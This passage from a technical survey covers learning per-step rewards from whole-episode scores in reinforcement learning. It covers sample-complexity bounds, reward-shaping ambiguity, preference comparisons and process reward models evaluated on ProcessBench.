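Ren and Xie also determined how many episodes a learner needs when it has one noisy score per episode. They let each step reward lie between 0 and 1, so returns can be as large as H. Their algorithm comes within ε of the best policy π* after about

H⁴ C(π*) / ε²

episodes, apart from logarithmic factors. They prove that no method can improve on H⁴/ε² in general, even on a chain with one state per step, two actions and a coverage coefficient of at most 2. For step rewards, the corresponding lower bound from earlier work is H³/ε². Ren and Xie conclude that compressing H rewards into one score costs one extra factor of H.

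This difficulty comes from noise in the scores. The model allows an episode's score to be randomly either 0 or H, with the right average, while changing one action shifts that average by at most 1. If the scores on the chain were exact, H + 1 well-chosen episodes would determine the difference between the two actions at every step.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis about trustworthy AI systems, finds another moderate gap for verifiers, which learn to judge whether a chain of reasoning is correct. Under a condition it calls chain non-redundancy, learning from final outcomes takes about n/ln n times as many examples as learning from step labels, where n is the number of steps. The ratio is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100.

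Ren and Xie's algorithm needs the data to cover only the best policy well, whereas the split-dataset method needs good coverage of every policy it might choose. The difference comes from pessimism. For each policy, Ren and Xie's algorithm chooses a reward and a Q-function together, balancing a low estimate of the policy's value against a good fit to the data. This prevents it from selecting a poorly covered policy just because it overestimated that policy's value.

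### Scores that are not sums

All these guarantees assume that the expected score is a sum of Markov rewards. Suppose instead that the score is 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, like a combination lock with two positions at each of H steps. Random data cover every single action well, with a coefficient of 2, but only one attempt in 2ᴴ opens the lock. Ren and Xie prove that for scores of this form, any method that learns from n recorded episodes must, on some task, lose at least

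¼ (1 − n / 2ᴴ⁻¹)

of a possible score of 1. With 20 steps, a guaranteed loss below 1/8 takes more than 262,144 episodes. If the learner instead saw whether each step had succeeded, one episode would reveal the whole combination.

If the state includes all earlier actions, the score is again a sum of per-step rewards, with the whole score as the reward for the last step. But the coverage coefficient of the winning policy rises from 2 to 2ᴴ, so the difficulty remains. Answer checkers that accept a chain of steps only if every step is correct can have this structure.

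Ren and Xie show that polynomially many episodes are enough to learn a good policy for some scores that are not sums of step rewards. Their guarantee depends on a coefficient κ, the largest possible ratio, over pairs of candidate rewards, of the squared differences in their step rewards to the squared difference in their scores, both averaged over the data. If two different candidates give the same score in every episode, κ is infinite and the guarantee is empty. This more general result therefore requires identifiable step rewards, unlike their result for sums.

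### When the agent gathers its own data

An agent that learns online chooses its own episodes, so no fixed dataset determines C(π). Chen and colleagues use *coverability*, which is the smallest coverage coefficient that a single dataset could achieve for all the policies under consideration. In the 20-step task with two actions, coverability is 2, because a dataset with both actions equally common at every step gives every policy a coverage coefficient of at most 2.

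Their main algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best after about

C_cov · D · H³ / ε²

episodes, apart from logarithmic factors. C_cov is the coverability, D measures the size of the sets of candidate rewards and Q-functions on a logarithmic scale, and returns lie between 0 and 1. This is only about H times as many episodes as a comparable algorithm needs with step rewards. The guarantee assumes that the candidates include good approximations of the true reward and the optimal Q-values. It also assumes that a Bellman update of any candidate Q-function stays close to a set of functions that the learner can represent.

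In each round, the algorithm optimistically chooses a reward and a Q-function that predict a high return while also fitting the observed returns and the Bellman equation well. For each h from 1 to H, the agent then runs an episode in which it follows the resulting policy for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy after that. Because the endings always come from the same policy, these episodes test how well the model predicts the effect of the action at step h.

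If transitions are deterministic, a simpler version works without a separate reward model. Any Q-function implies a reward of Q(s, a) minus the highest Q-value in the next state, so the learner can train the Q-function by fitting the sum of these rewards over each episode to that episode's return.

For tasks with few states, Efroni and colleagues earlier proved that the total return lost over K episodes grows only in proportion to √K, up to logarithmic factors. When the transitions are known, their optimistic algorithm gives a bonus to policies whose average visit counts are poorly covered by the data. Shaping directions don't affect this bonus because no policy's visit counts have a component along them. The agent therefore doesn't use episodes to try to resolve reward differences that returns can't determine.

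### How fitting the reward first can get stuck

It would be simpler to fit a reward to the returns first and then explore as if it were correct. Chen and colleagues give a small example in which this never finds the best policy. Both actions at the start lead to the same second state, where the agent chooses L or R. The learner considers two rewards:

| | Any first action | L | R | Total with L | Total with R |
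|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even reward (true) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Late reward | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

The two rewards sum to the same return when the agent plays R and differ only in the total they give for L. If the agent has never tried L, both fit the data perfectly, and the regression may select the late reward.

The agent then chooses among four Q-functions. It keeps those whose accumulated squared Bellman error is below a threshold and follows the one that predicts the highest return. With the late reward, each episode that ends in R adds the following errors:

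| Q-function | Start | L | R | Squared error per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q₁ (correct) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Q₂ | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Q₃ | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| Q₄ | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0 |

Only Q₁ and Q₂ favour L. Q₃ predicts a higher return than either and is ruled out no sooner, so the agent follows Q₃ and plays R. After enough episodes only Q₄ is left, and it also favours R. The agent never tries L, and its data never contradict the late reward.

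Choosing the reward and the Q-function together avoids the trap. Q₃ has an error of 0.04 per episode under either reward, so it eventually loses its advantage. Two pairs fit perfectly. Q₁ with the even reward predicts 0.40, and Q₄ with the late reward predicts 0.39. The optimistic agent then selects the first pair and plays L, and the return of 0.40 rules out the late reward.

The failure occurs only if the regression keeps breaking the tie in favour of the late reward. A learner that broke ties at random would eventually select the even reward and try L. Even when the failure occurs, the loss is only 0.01. The example proves that the two-stage method has no general guarantee, but it doesn't show that the method often fails in practice.

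### A task that needs exponentially many episodes

Chen and colleagues' two-step task takes exponentially many episodes to learn from totals. Its actions are N unit vectors in d dimensions. One of them, v, is the best action, but it is unknown to the learner. Let x be the inner product of the chosen action with v, which is 1 for v and at most 2/3 for every other action.

The first action leads to a state that records the chosen direction, and the second action has no effect. The average rewards are

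- first step: ⅓ [max(x − 2/3, 0) + x + 1];
- second step: ⅓ [1 − x].

The x in the first reward cancels the −x in the second:

| First action | x | First reward | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong direction | 0.4 | 0.467 | 0.200 | 0.667 |
| Another wrong direction | −0.2 | 0.267 | 0.400 | 0.667 |
| v | 1 | 0.778 | 0 | 0.778 |

A learner given step rewards can work out x from the second reward. Each value of x is a linear measurement of v, so the learner can combine measurements from different directions. With noise, it needs only about d²/ε² episodes. A learner given only totals gets the same average of 2/3 from every wrong direction, so it can't use wrong guesses to locate v. It has to try the directions one by one, and their number can grow exponentially with d. For d = 100, the construction allows about 640 million directions.

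The term that cancels is potential shaping, with a potential of x/3 at the second state. Step rewards are useful here because this term happens to reveal v, and adding up the rewards removes it. A learner with the exact return of every action would still find v immediately, so the missing information only makes the search longer.

### Which assumption makes the difference

This result is compatible with the positive one because the task has very high coverability. The first action is one of N directions, so in any dataset at least one direction has a share of at most 1/N. A policy that always chooses that direction visits it at least N times as often as the dataset does. C_cov is therefore at least N, so the positive bound also grows exponentially with d.

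The positive result requires low coverability but allows rewards of almost any form. In the negative example, coverability is high, but the rewards have a simple form with only d unknown numbers. When the learner sees each step's reward, a simple form can substitute for low coverability, because a few measurements predict the rewards of untried actions. If it sees only the total, it can lose this advantage, because the sum of two simple rewards may be much harder to learn than either one. In this example, seeing the second step's reward alone would restore the advantage.

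## Observations that reduce the ambiguity, and uses that need it reduced

Some uses of per-step rewards need more than a guarantee about the best policy. A robot may have to reuse a learned reward in a building with a different layout, or a reader may want to know which line of a calculation is wrong. Additional complete episodes from the same starting state don't help with either, but some other observations do.

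### Starting or stopping in the middle

In the original tree, aL, aR, bL and bR return 3, 1, 2 and 0. These returns don't determine the reward c for a or the reward d for b. Suppose the environment gives one point for a and none for b, so c = 1 and d = 0. Running aL again returns 3, as it would for any c, because any increase in the reward for a is offset by an equal decrease in the reward for L.

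An episode that starts in A breaks this link. If the agent plays L there, the return is r(A, L) = 3 − c. The learner observes a return of 2 and concludes that c = 1.

The potentials give the same answer. Suppose a candidate reward differs from the true one by shaping with potential Φ. In a complete episode through A, the candidate gains Φ(A) on the first step and loses it on the second. An episode that starts in A includes only the loss, so the candidate fits the new return only if Φ(A) = 0, while Φ(B) can still take any value. The condition on Φ(A) also follows from Theorem 3.7, which requires a potential of 0 at every start state.

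If the agent plays a, the episode stops in A, and the score counts the reward so far, then the score is c, because the episode includes only the gain. Φ(A) again has to be 0.

In the maze with 500 free numbers, starting runs on randomly chosen squares would remove all 500. A time limit would also remove them if the agent could be on any square when time ran out. Simulated robot tasks often have such a limit, which may be one reason Generative Return Decomposition came close to the true step rewards on the Ant task.

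The score of an unfinished episode reduces the ambiguity only if it counts the reward the agent has earned so far. If a referee stops a chess game at move 20 and awards it to the player with the better position, the score is a forecast of the result and doesn't show what the first 20 moves earned.

### Labels and comparisons

The most direct way to reduce the ambiguity is to label individual steps with their true rewards. In the tree, one label on a, on L in A or on R in A fixes c, because the returns then determine the other two rewards. The learner therefore needs one well-placed label for each free number, which can be far fewer than one for each step. The three-token texts have 14 unknown rewards but need only six labels. For long texts this saves few labels, because nearly every reward within a single answer is free.

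People often find it easier to compare two pieces of behaviour than to put a number on one. Skalse and colleagues study comparisons of *fragments*, which are stretches of an episode that may start and stop anywhere. They assume that a person prefers fragment 2 to fragment 1 with probability

exp(βG₂) / [exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)],

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the fragments and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. Theorem 3.8 states that these probabilities, for all pairs of possible fragments, determine the reward of every possible transition.

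The proof compares a single transition with an empty fragment, whose return is 0. If the person prefers the transition with probability p, its reward is (1/β) log[p/(1 − p)]. With β = 1, for example, a transition preferred to the empty fragment 73% of the time has a reward of log(0.73/0.27), or about 1.

A learner that also knows the returns can avoid asking people the odd question of how a step compares with nothing. It can instead ask them to compare a with L in A, whose rewards differ by c − (3 − c) = 2c − 3. If they prefer a 27% of the time, the difference is −1 and c = 1. Comparing a with b gives only c − d.

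The theorem depends heavily on the form of the errors. Someone who never made a mistake would always prefer L in A to a, so the learner could conclude only that c is below 1.5. Noisy comparisons are more informative here because the frequency of mistakes shows how close the two rewards are. Real people may not err in this pattern, in which case the inferred sizes would be wrong.

Comparisons of complete episodes don't determine the potentials (Theorem 3.9). The returns of aL and bL differ by 1 in every decomposition, so a person with β = 1 prefers aL 73% of the time whatever c and d are. Expert demonstrations don't determine the potentials either, because the expert's choices depend on the actions' advantages, which shaping doesn't change.

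The following table adds one observation at a time to the four known returns:

| Extra observation | Quantity it measures | Result if c = 1 and d = 0 | What remains free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another complete run of aL | 3 | 3 | c and d |
| Episode that starts in A and plays L | 3 − c | 2 | d |
| Episode that stops in A | c | 1 | d |
| Label on R in A | 1 − c | 0 | d |
| Noisy comparisons of a with L in A | 2c − 3 | −1 | d |
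| Noisy comparisons of a with b | c − d | 1 | c and d, moving together |
| Noisy comparisons of aL with bL | 1 | 1 | c and d |

### What restarts measure

Restarting an attempt from the middle to estimate a Q-value or an advantage differs from running an episode that starts in A, because the final score also includes whatever the agent earned before the restart. After a, the average score is 2 if the agent picks L or R at random and 3 if it always plays L, whatever the value of c. Restarts therefore measure how well a particular policy will do from that point, but they don't show what a earned.

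*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes how researchers turn these averages into step labels. Each step's label is the fraction of sampled continuations that reach the reference answer.

The fraction of continuations that reach a correct answer can be high after a wrong step if the model usually corrects the mistake. It can also be low after a correct step if the rest of the problem is hard. Sampling more continuations makes the estimate of this fraction more precise, but it doesn't establish whether the step was correct.

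To avoid the computation that sampling requires, *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict the value of an unfinished text. The model reads the text along with other attempts at the same problem and their scores, but it must not see how the current attempt ends. When it was allowed to see the ending, it reached zero training loss by copying the final score, and its values for single tokens did not correlate with those of the model trained without the ending.

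### Reusing the reward when transitions change

A robot may learn its reward in a simulator and then use it in a real building, where the same actions have different results. Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues shows that a reward function can give every action the correct expected reward in the simulator, yet give arbitrary expected rewards in the building wherever the transitions differ.

For example, suppose an action leads to A or B with equal probability and the true reward is 1 in both cases. A candidate that gives 496 for landing in A and −494 for landing in B also averages 1. If the action leads to A 60% of the time in a new environment, the true average is still 1, but the candidate's is 100. Because there are two rewards to set and two averages to match, other candidates could give any other average in the new environment while still averaging 1 in the original.

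The theorem assumes that rewards depend on the next state and that the data determine only the expected reward of each action, as exact Q-values do. Exact returns determine more, because episodes that land in A and episodes that land in B have separate returns. The candidate would raise the returns for A by 495 and lower those for B by 495, so the learner would reject it. If the new environment changes only the probabilities of transitions that were already possible, a learner that knows every exact return can still find the best policy, because the returns determine the rewards on those transitions up to shaping.

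Transitions that were impossible before are a bigger problem. If the reward may depend on the next state, the old returns don't constrain the reward for a new transition. Requiring a reward of the form r(s, a) removes this freedom but creates another problem. In the tree, r(start, a) includes the potential of A because a always led to A. If a now leads somewhere else, that potential no longer cancels.

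Suppose someone swaps the corridors, so that a now leads to B and b leads to A. The rewards for the actions stay the same. With L as the second action, the three decompositions from the start give these totals:

| | All at the end (c = 0, d = 0) | One point for a (c = 1, d = 0) | Two points for b (c = 0, d = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, then L in B | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| b, then L in A | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Best first action | b | a | b |

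All three decompositions agreed on every return before the swap. Afterwards, an agent that follows the first takes b and an agent that follows the second takes a, and the wrong choice gets 2 instead of 3. In the old layout, taking a and arriving in A always happened together, so the returns could not show which of the two earned the point.

In general, a is better after the swap if c − d is above 1/2. One episode in the new layout is enough to check this, because playing a and then L returns c + 2 − d, which gives c − d. The remaining free number no longer affects the choice. Skalse and colleagues suggest more generally that data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity, whereas most data sources within one environment leave similar ambiguity.

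### Reading step rewards as an explanation

The sign of a step's reward, or its rank within the episode, may reflect only how the method selects among the decompositions, and not whether the step went right or wrong. In the episode aL, setting c = 0 gives all the credit to L. Setting c = 5 gives 5 to a and −2 to L, so L looks like a mistake, although it is the better action in A. Both values of c predict all four returns exactly.

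Statements about alternatives are safer because they compare whole returns. Whatever c and d are, playing R instead of L in A would have lowered the return by 2, and playing b instead of a, followed by L, would have lowered it by 1.

Dividing the score equally among the steps is no better as an explanation. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports separate judgements of each step in 1,000 mathematics solutions by the model Qwen3-8B. In solutions with a correct final answer, 350 of 1,928 steps (18.2%) were wrong. In solutions with a wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct. Someone reading a single solution cannot average over many of them as a learning algorithm can.

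A change in value has a clearer meaning. If a model's chance of success falls from 80% to 30% after a step, that step hurt its prospects. In an example from Manvi and colleagues, the model makes a mistake and later finds the right answer. Their value function penalises the mistake and rewards the correction, while GRPO rewards every token of the attempt.

Still, an incorrect step can raise the chance of a correct final answer. For example, a second sign error in a solution can cancel an earlier one and restore the right number.

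### Finding the faulty step

Checking a chain of reasoning requires knowing whether each step is valid, meaning that it follows from what came before. The final answer is often not enough to determine this. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning after each step as either valid or containing an unresolved error. A correct answer is consistent with reasoning that was valid throughout, but also with an error that was later corrected. If ten steps lead to a wrong answer, the first error could be at any of them. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) notes that step labels often reveal errors "invisible from final answers".

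Most tests measure whether a method can find the first wrong step. Later errors are harder to define, since a step may follow correctly from a false result. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) gives this ambiguity as its reason for targeting the first error.

Even when an early error does affect the final outcomes, the effect may be too small to detect. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, considers two hypotheses that differ only in whether step t is valid. Let Δ² measure how different the possible states are right after step t under the two hypotheses. (The measure is the χ²-divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions.) Later steps may repair the error, or introduce new errors into sound reasoning, so the two cases become more alike. If each later step leaves at most a fraction η of the difference, the difference in outcomes after H steps is at most

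η^(H−t) Δ².

When this quantity is at most 1, a test that uses only final outcomes needs at least

(1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) Δ²)

of them, where ε is the sum of its false-alarm and miss probabilities.

Suppose each later step has a 5% chance of making valid reasoning invalid, and the same chance of making invalid reasoning valid. Then η = (1 − 2 × 0.05)² = 0.81. With Δ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, the test needs about 30,000 outcomes for a step 50 steps before the end, and more than a billion for one 100 steps before the end.

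This difficulty differs from the one caused by the free potentials, because enough outcomes would separate the two hypotheses, while no number of complete episodes would determine c. The bound also applies only to tests that use just the outcomes. Someone who reads the steps may spot the error immediately.

Emadi also examines whether restarts could overcome the limit. Continuations of the same opening tend to succeed or fail together. In an experiment on grade-school mathematics problems, their outcomes had a correlation of about 0.49, so any number of continuations gave only about as much information as two independent outcomes. This limits what a learner can infer about reasoning in general from a few openings, but it shouldn't limit the estimate for one particular opening, because separate samples from the same fixed text are independent.

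### Labels at intervals

Emadi shows that inspecting the reasoning at step u changes the exponent in the bound from H − t to u − t. If every step loses information at the same rate, the hardest step to judge is the one with the longest wait until the next check, and evenly spaced checks minimize that wait. With m checks, the longest wait is H/(m + 1) steps, rounded up.

Emadi applies this to a chip factory with 50 production stages and 10,000 test wafers. The number of steps over which a test can still work, which he calls the critical horizon, is roughly

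ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η),

where n is the number of outcomes. With Δ² = 0.2 and η = 0.85, it is 47 stages, so final testing can't reliably detect faults in the first few. One check in the middle reduces the longest wait to 25. With η = 0.90, the horizon is 72 stages, and the bound no longer rules out final testing alone. More outcomes help much less than a check does. Doubling the number of wafers at η = 0.85 would extend the horizon by only about four stages.

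Checks should be closer together in stages that lose information faster. In a simulation with 20 steps, three checks and the same rate of loss at every step, as the theory assumes, spacing the checks evenly gave a worst-case error 40–47% lower than placing them early, late or at random. For long processes, the number of checks has to grow almost in proportion to the number of steps to keep the amount of data needed from growing exponentially.

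Checks at intervals also leave some of the original ambiguity. If the learner receives a running total of the rewards after every ten tokens, it can compute the sum of each group of ten, but within a single text, nine rewards in each group can still vary freely. If a check at step 10 is clean and one at step 20 finds an error, any of the last ten steps could have introduced it, so someone still has to look at the steps in between to locate it exactly.

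### Step scores tested against step labels

Gan and colleagues compared three scorers, all trained from the language model Qwen3-4B. The outcome-trained scorer used the correctness of the final answer as the target for every step. The step-trained scorer used a fifth of PRM800K, a collection of solutions in which people marked each step as right or wrong up to the first error. The third scorer, the paper's own method, used both kinds of data.

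They tested the scorers in three ways. On ProcessBench, a scorer has to find the first wrong step of a mathematics solution or recognise that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions. In the second test, the scorer picked the best of 8 to 128 answers to each problem. In the third, its step scores helped train another model with reinforcement learning whenever all of that model's attempts at a problem had failed. All results are percentages:

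| Training data | Finding the first error (F1) | Picking an answer (accuracy) | Training a model (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcomes | 37.6 | 73.9 | 62.9 |
| Human step labels | 56.6 | 69.1 | 59.0 |
| Both | 65.8 | 74.4 | 65.4 |

The scorer trained on final outcomes was better than the one trained on step labels for picking answers and for training a model, but much worse for finding errors. This would make sense if it estimates the chance of eventual success, which helps in choosing between answers but can be low before any mistake or high after a mistake that the model usually repairs. The two scorers also learned from different sets of solutions, so the type of label may not explain the whole gap.

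Stronger assumptions narrowed the gap. The combined method assumes that reasoning starts out valid, and it estimates the probability that each step breaks valid reasoning and the probability that it repairs invalid reasoning. When Gan and colleagues trained this version on outcomes alone, it scored 56.2 on ProcessBench, almost the same as the ordinary scorer trained on human labels. Although the outcomes were no more informative than before, the model of breaks and repairs, together with what Qwen3-4B had already learned, excluded many of the explanations they allowed.

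*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, labels each step and then judges whether the final answer is correct. Training rewards only the final judgement. Training with 3,200 solutions raised the ProcessBench score of a Qwen3-4B model from 63.8 to 77.7. A version of the model that had already learned to reason at length reached 85.2.

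Two earlier methods that learn step scores from outcomes reached only 41.5 (using log-probability ratios) and 45.3 with 197,000 solutions and the same starting model. A third method, which learns from the success rate of restarts, reached 61.7. All three did worse than asking the untrained model to check the steps. Much of the ability to find errors therefore came from what the model had learned about mathematics before this training.

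Fan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much the written reasoning must reveal about the validity of the steps:

uncertainty about the outcome − uncertainty due to wrong judgements − uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the validity of every step is known.

The first term is the uncertainty before the model starts to reason. The bound is highest when the outcome is hard to guess, the final judgements are accurate and valid steps nearly guarantee a correct answer. But an outcome with two possible values carries at most one bit, so the bound cannot exceed one bit. Naming the first wrong step out of ten, or saying that there is none, can take about 3.5 bits. The remaining information has to come from the model's own ability to judge the steps.

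Two further experiments support this reading. In the first, training added only 0.7 points to a starting score of 47.5 when the model had to give its labels without written reasoning, compared with 13.9 points when it used written reasoning. In the second, an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, quickly improved at judging final answers, but its score for finding errors peaked early and then fell. The reward for correct final judgements was compatible with both better and worse step labels, and continued training moved this model towards the worse ones.

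The improvement was smaller for agents that use tools. Across three models, training on outcomes raised the accuracy of finding the first error by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points on average. Fan and colleagues attribute the smaller improvement to a weaker link between steps and outcomes. An agent can fail because it never looked up a customer's booking, even if every step it took was sensible.
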